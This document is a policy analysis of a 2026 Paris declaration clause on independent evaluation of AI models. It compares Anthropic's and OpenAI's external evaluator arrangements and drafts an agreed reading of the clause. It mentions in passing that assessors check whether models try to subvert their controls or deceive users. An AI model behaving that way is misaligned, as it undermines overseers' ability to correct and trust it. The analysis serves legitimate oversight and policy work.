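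To reduce the risk, regulators should penalize a company for breaking a promise while it is in force, or for hiding a change, but not for retreating from a promise if it announces and explains the retreat in advance. The notice period should be longer where the danger crosses borders and is irreversible, because others will need time to respond. Under such a rule, a company has little more to lose from making an ambitious promise than a modest one, as long as it is willing to give timely public notice before it stops keeping it.

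## One clause of the Paris declaration worked through

Developers that signed the Paris declaration promised to help outsiders test their models, but they attached so many conditions that two companies could read the promise very differently. They commit to disclose "model capabilities, limitations, and known risks". In the same sentence they commit to "support the evaluation of models by qualified independent evaluators". The text from the Government of the Netherlands surrounds the testing promise with qualifiers:

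- "Where appropriate" comes before the promise and "as appropriate" after it, but the drafters did not specify who decides what is appropriate.
- "Proportionate to the risk" lets a company that makes video avatars do less than one whose model might help with a cyberattack. It is unclear whether a company should estimate the risk before or after it adds safeguards.
- "Consistent with existing practices and arrangements" could refer to the company's own practices or the industry's. "Existing" could mean on 9 November 2026, when leaders signed, or whenever someone applies the clause.

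The declaration also does not define "support", "qualified", "independent" or even "models". Anthropic and OpenAI both signed it, and each has published an account of how it works with outside evaluators.

### Anthropic's evaluators

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had started giving staff from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access much like an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish all its safety information, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Instead, METR sees the information and publishes its conclusions.

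Six METR staff have desks and equipment at Anthropic, and roughly the same access as its own risk team. According to the Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, they do not see customer data or legally privileged material, and they usually do not see the architecture of Anthropic's models. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. It can require redactions in categories fixed in advance, but it also decides what falls into those categories, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

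Only METR has these terms. Anthropic sorts evaluators into three levels. At the lowest, it chooses what they see, and they need its approval to publish. METR had worked under stricter terms shortly before. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it. It did neither, and they changed none of their conclusions.

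Redaction mattered much more in November. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, not just the fixed categories it had announced. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose how much they relied on the missing evidence.

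Some of METR's published findings were unwelcome. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### OpenAI's assessors

OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November, a week after the declaration. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each has its own task:

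- Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to find out whether models try to subvert the controls on them, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
- Transluce will spend six weeks checking whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception and similar behaviour.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

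OpenAI decides what Transluce can see and must approve the staff Transluce sends. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce also discloses an important limit, which is that it may not publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally. The OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee will get the complete report.

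Critics had expected more because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees. Apollo Research has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

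Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) praises the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge. Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. That is a good reason to doubt the pledge, but it does not show a breach of the Paris clause, which does not mention employees' access.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
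| Evaluators | Six METR staff | Six from Apollo Research, plus teams from Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
| Scope | Risk levels, incidents and how safeguards work in practice | A set task for each organisation |
| Access | Close to that of the company's own risk team | What OpenAI agrees each task needs |
| Right to publish | Yes, with no company veto | Yes, but Transluce may not report on internal-only models |
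| Redaction | Fixed categories, which Anthropic applies; any non-public information in the November assessment | OpenAI may request it for confidential information, but not, in Apollo Research's case, just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Delay | None reported | OpenAI may ask for one |

### What the clause permits

The clause doesn't specify a number of evaluators, so six people from one organisation and teams from four are both fine. It also allows set tasks, at least if they cover the model's main dangers. Limits on contact with employees are probably acceptable too, because the promise is to support evaluating models, and an evaluator can learn a lot about a model without reading staff messages.

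The clause is less clear about redaction. The testing promise does not mention publication, which suggests that a company could keep every result private. But the same sentence commits developers to disclose known risks. If Transluce told OpenAI that a model deceives its users, OpenAI would know of that risk and have to disclose it in some form, even if it had redacted the details from Transluce's report. OpenAI could answer that the closing words, "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", apply to disclosure as well as testing, and the punctuation allows either reading.

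It is also unclear whether "models" includes unreleased models. In the declaration's next sentence, developers promise ways to shut models down "including during training and internal use". The drafters may have mentioned internal use there because they did not mean it in the testing clause, or both sentences may be about the same models. The second reading is slightly stronger, because the declaration elsewhere calls for independent evaluation "across the model lifecycle".

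### Two readings and a case

On the lenient reading, each company decides what is appropriate and need not do more than it already does. On the demanding reading, a company with a dangerous model must let a qualified outsider evaluate it, and the qualifiers affect only how the evaluation is done.

Suppose a signatory has a model that can break into well-defended company networks. It has used the model internally for four months to write software, has never let an outsider test a model before release, and plans to continue as before. The signatory has broken its promise on the demanding reading but kept it on the lenient one, because having no outside evaluators is consistent with its existing practice.

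The lenient reading has some support in the text. The drafters used "appropriate" twice, which looks like a deliberate concession, and companies may have signed because of it. They also wrote "building on existing frameworks" in another commitment, so they could have used similar wording here if they had wanted companies to go further.

A company that starts outside testing is usually still acting consistently with its existing arrangements, unless the testing would breach a contract or a security rule. If the clause required only what each company already did, the signatories would have promised nothing new, even though they called rigorous evaluation standards an "absolute necessity". The French president, Emmanuel Macron, who hosted the meeting, said afterwards in a post (reproduced by Stanciuc) that everyone had committed to better independent and public evaluation of the most advanced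 models' risks. His summary cannot bind the companies, but it shows how at least one signatory reads the text.

The demanding reading is therefore better on whether to test a dangerous model, and the lenient one on how to do it.

### Which differences to tolerate

Under the test for tolerable difference, signatories should have little latitude when harm crosses borders and is irreversible. Harm from a biological weapon clearly meets both conditions, and harm from a major cyberattack may too. For models that could help with either, signatories should insist that an outside evaluator looks for the main dangers and can publish its conclusions. They can tolerate differences in how many evaluators there are, how long they stay and whether they have access to Slack, as long as the evaluators can report publicly what they could not see.

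For internal-only models, a complete lack of outside evaluation would be unacceptable, and so would a veto over the conclusions. Transluce's restriction on these models is close to the limit of what is acceptable. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of finished models could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose earlier in development. Apollo Research hopes to do more of this work, so it has an interest in the argument, but the example is good. A severe danger in an internal model should not stay secret just because the model is not for sale. OpenAI has already agreed to let Apollo Research publish a report covering internal deployment, so some publication is evidently possible.

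For a model with no plausible route to severe harm, the company can reasonably choose its own approach and publish its reasons.

### A draft common understanding

The signatories could record an agreed reading in a few sentences. This draft is an illustration, and nobody has proposed or adopted it:

> **Illustration (first draft)** If a developer cannot rule out that a model could cause severe harm across borders, "appropriate" support means that an independent evaluator examines the model before wide internal use and before release. An evaluator is independent if it holds no equity in the developer, does not depend on it for money and can publish its conclusions without the developer's approval. "Existing practices and arrangements" affect how a developer gives access but do not excuse it from giving access.

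Most of the definition of independence comes from Anthropic, which says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. That definition still leaves hard cases, such as the consultancy Accenture, which Anthropic uses as an evaluator. Anthropic pays Accenture directly because the pooled or government funding it would prefer does not exist yet. Accenture is probably too large to depend on one client, but the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years, which gives Accenture a strong reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic. Anthropic aims to publish a proposal on government support for evaluators by 15 December, which may help.

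The nine governments on the Dutch list should adopt the understanding first, and then each company should accept or reject it in writing. France, as host, could keep a public list with dates. The declaration is not a treaty, so this would not be a subsequent agreement in the legal sense. The same caution applies, however, and the understanding would represent only the views of those who accept it. Research groups that support the declaration, such as Yoshua Bengio's LawZero, could comment on the draft.

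**What each signatory reports.** The signatories have already agreed to create a public repository for evaluation material, so companies could file a short form there for every model the understanding covers:

1. The evaluator, its source of funding and any other business it does with the company.
2. The dates when internal use, outside evaluation and release began.
3. Any access that the evaluator requested and the company refused.
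4. The redactions, by category, and whether the evaluator thinks its conclusions depend on them.
5. The number of days between the evaluator's final report and publication.
6. Whether the evaluator tested the model alone or with the software around it.

The last item comes from Irene Solaiman, policy chief of Hugging Face, another signatory. She warned that better surrounding software could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one, according to EconoTimes. Governments should also file a form, listing the evaluations their institutes have carried out and the evaluators they consider qualified.

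**How it changes.** The 60 days' notice suggested for other retreats would apply here too, and the looser arrangement would not count as "existing" until that period ended. Otherwise a company could lower the standard for itself by doing less. A company could end a pilot on its published end date without further notice, because companies would otherwise hesitate to try anything new. It would still need some evaluator for a dangerous model after the pilot ended.

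### Objections and one revision

A company's best objection would be that outside reviews take too long. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after its first warning about the model, while Transluce's pilot will take 42 days and Apollo Research's will take four months. Under the first draft, OpenAI would have had to restrict the model to a few staff while it waited, or accept a rushed review. Developers also keep training their models, so an evaluator's report may cover a version that is no longer in use by the time it is finished. There are also so few evaluators that METR works for both companies. A company could add that the first draft turns "where appropriate" into "always", which removes a qualifier the company relied on when it signed.

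Stanciuc reports that the French AI safety group CeSIA has said the declaration lacks teeth. The same criticism could apply to the first draft, because the company would still choose the evaluator, control much of what it sees and redact the evaluator's evidence. The company could then release the model however bad the report was.

Cotra (2026) strengthens this objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, arguing that it is too early to talk of "verifying" companies' claims because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might undermine human control. Cotra also argues that standards cannot develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgement. On that view, an evaluator's conclusion is worth much less to the public without the evidence behind it. METR's November assessment of Anthropic shows the problem, because readers could see the conclusions but not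 most of the best evidence for them.

Both objections are good enough to justify changes:

> **Illustration (revised draft).** If a developer cannot rule out that a model could cause severe harm across borders, "appropriate" support normally means evaluation by a body that has no equity in the developer and does not depend on it financially. The evaluator normally starts work within 30 days of the model's first internal use and reports before release. It may publish its conclusions and describe what the developer withheld, and it will give its complete report to the AI institute of a signatory government. If it finds a severe risk, the developer will publish a response before releasing the model.

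The company no longer has to wait before using a model internally, and the word "normally" lets it depart from the timetable if it explains why. In return, it accepts some risk that staff will spend a month with a dangerous model that no outsider has examined. The critic gains a government institute that sees the evidence the public cannot. The institute gets that evidence from the evaluator rather than the company, which makes selective editing harder. The duty to respond publicly goes a little beyond supporting an evaluation, but it fits the promise to disclose known risks.

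Companies might still refuse to let a foreign government see their secrets, especially since the United States has not signed. Letting each company choose among the signatory governments' institutes would help a little. The revised draft also would not stop a company from releasing a model after a damning report. A power to block releases would be a new obligation, which the signatories could not honestly present as an interpretation of "support".

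Neither company's published terms fully meet the revised draft. Anthropic would have to let METR give a government institute the evidence redacted from public reports, and OpenAI would have to let its assessors do the same. OpenAI also could not rely on Transluce to assess a dangerous model used only internally, because Transluce may not publish its conclusions about such a model.
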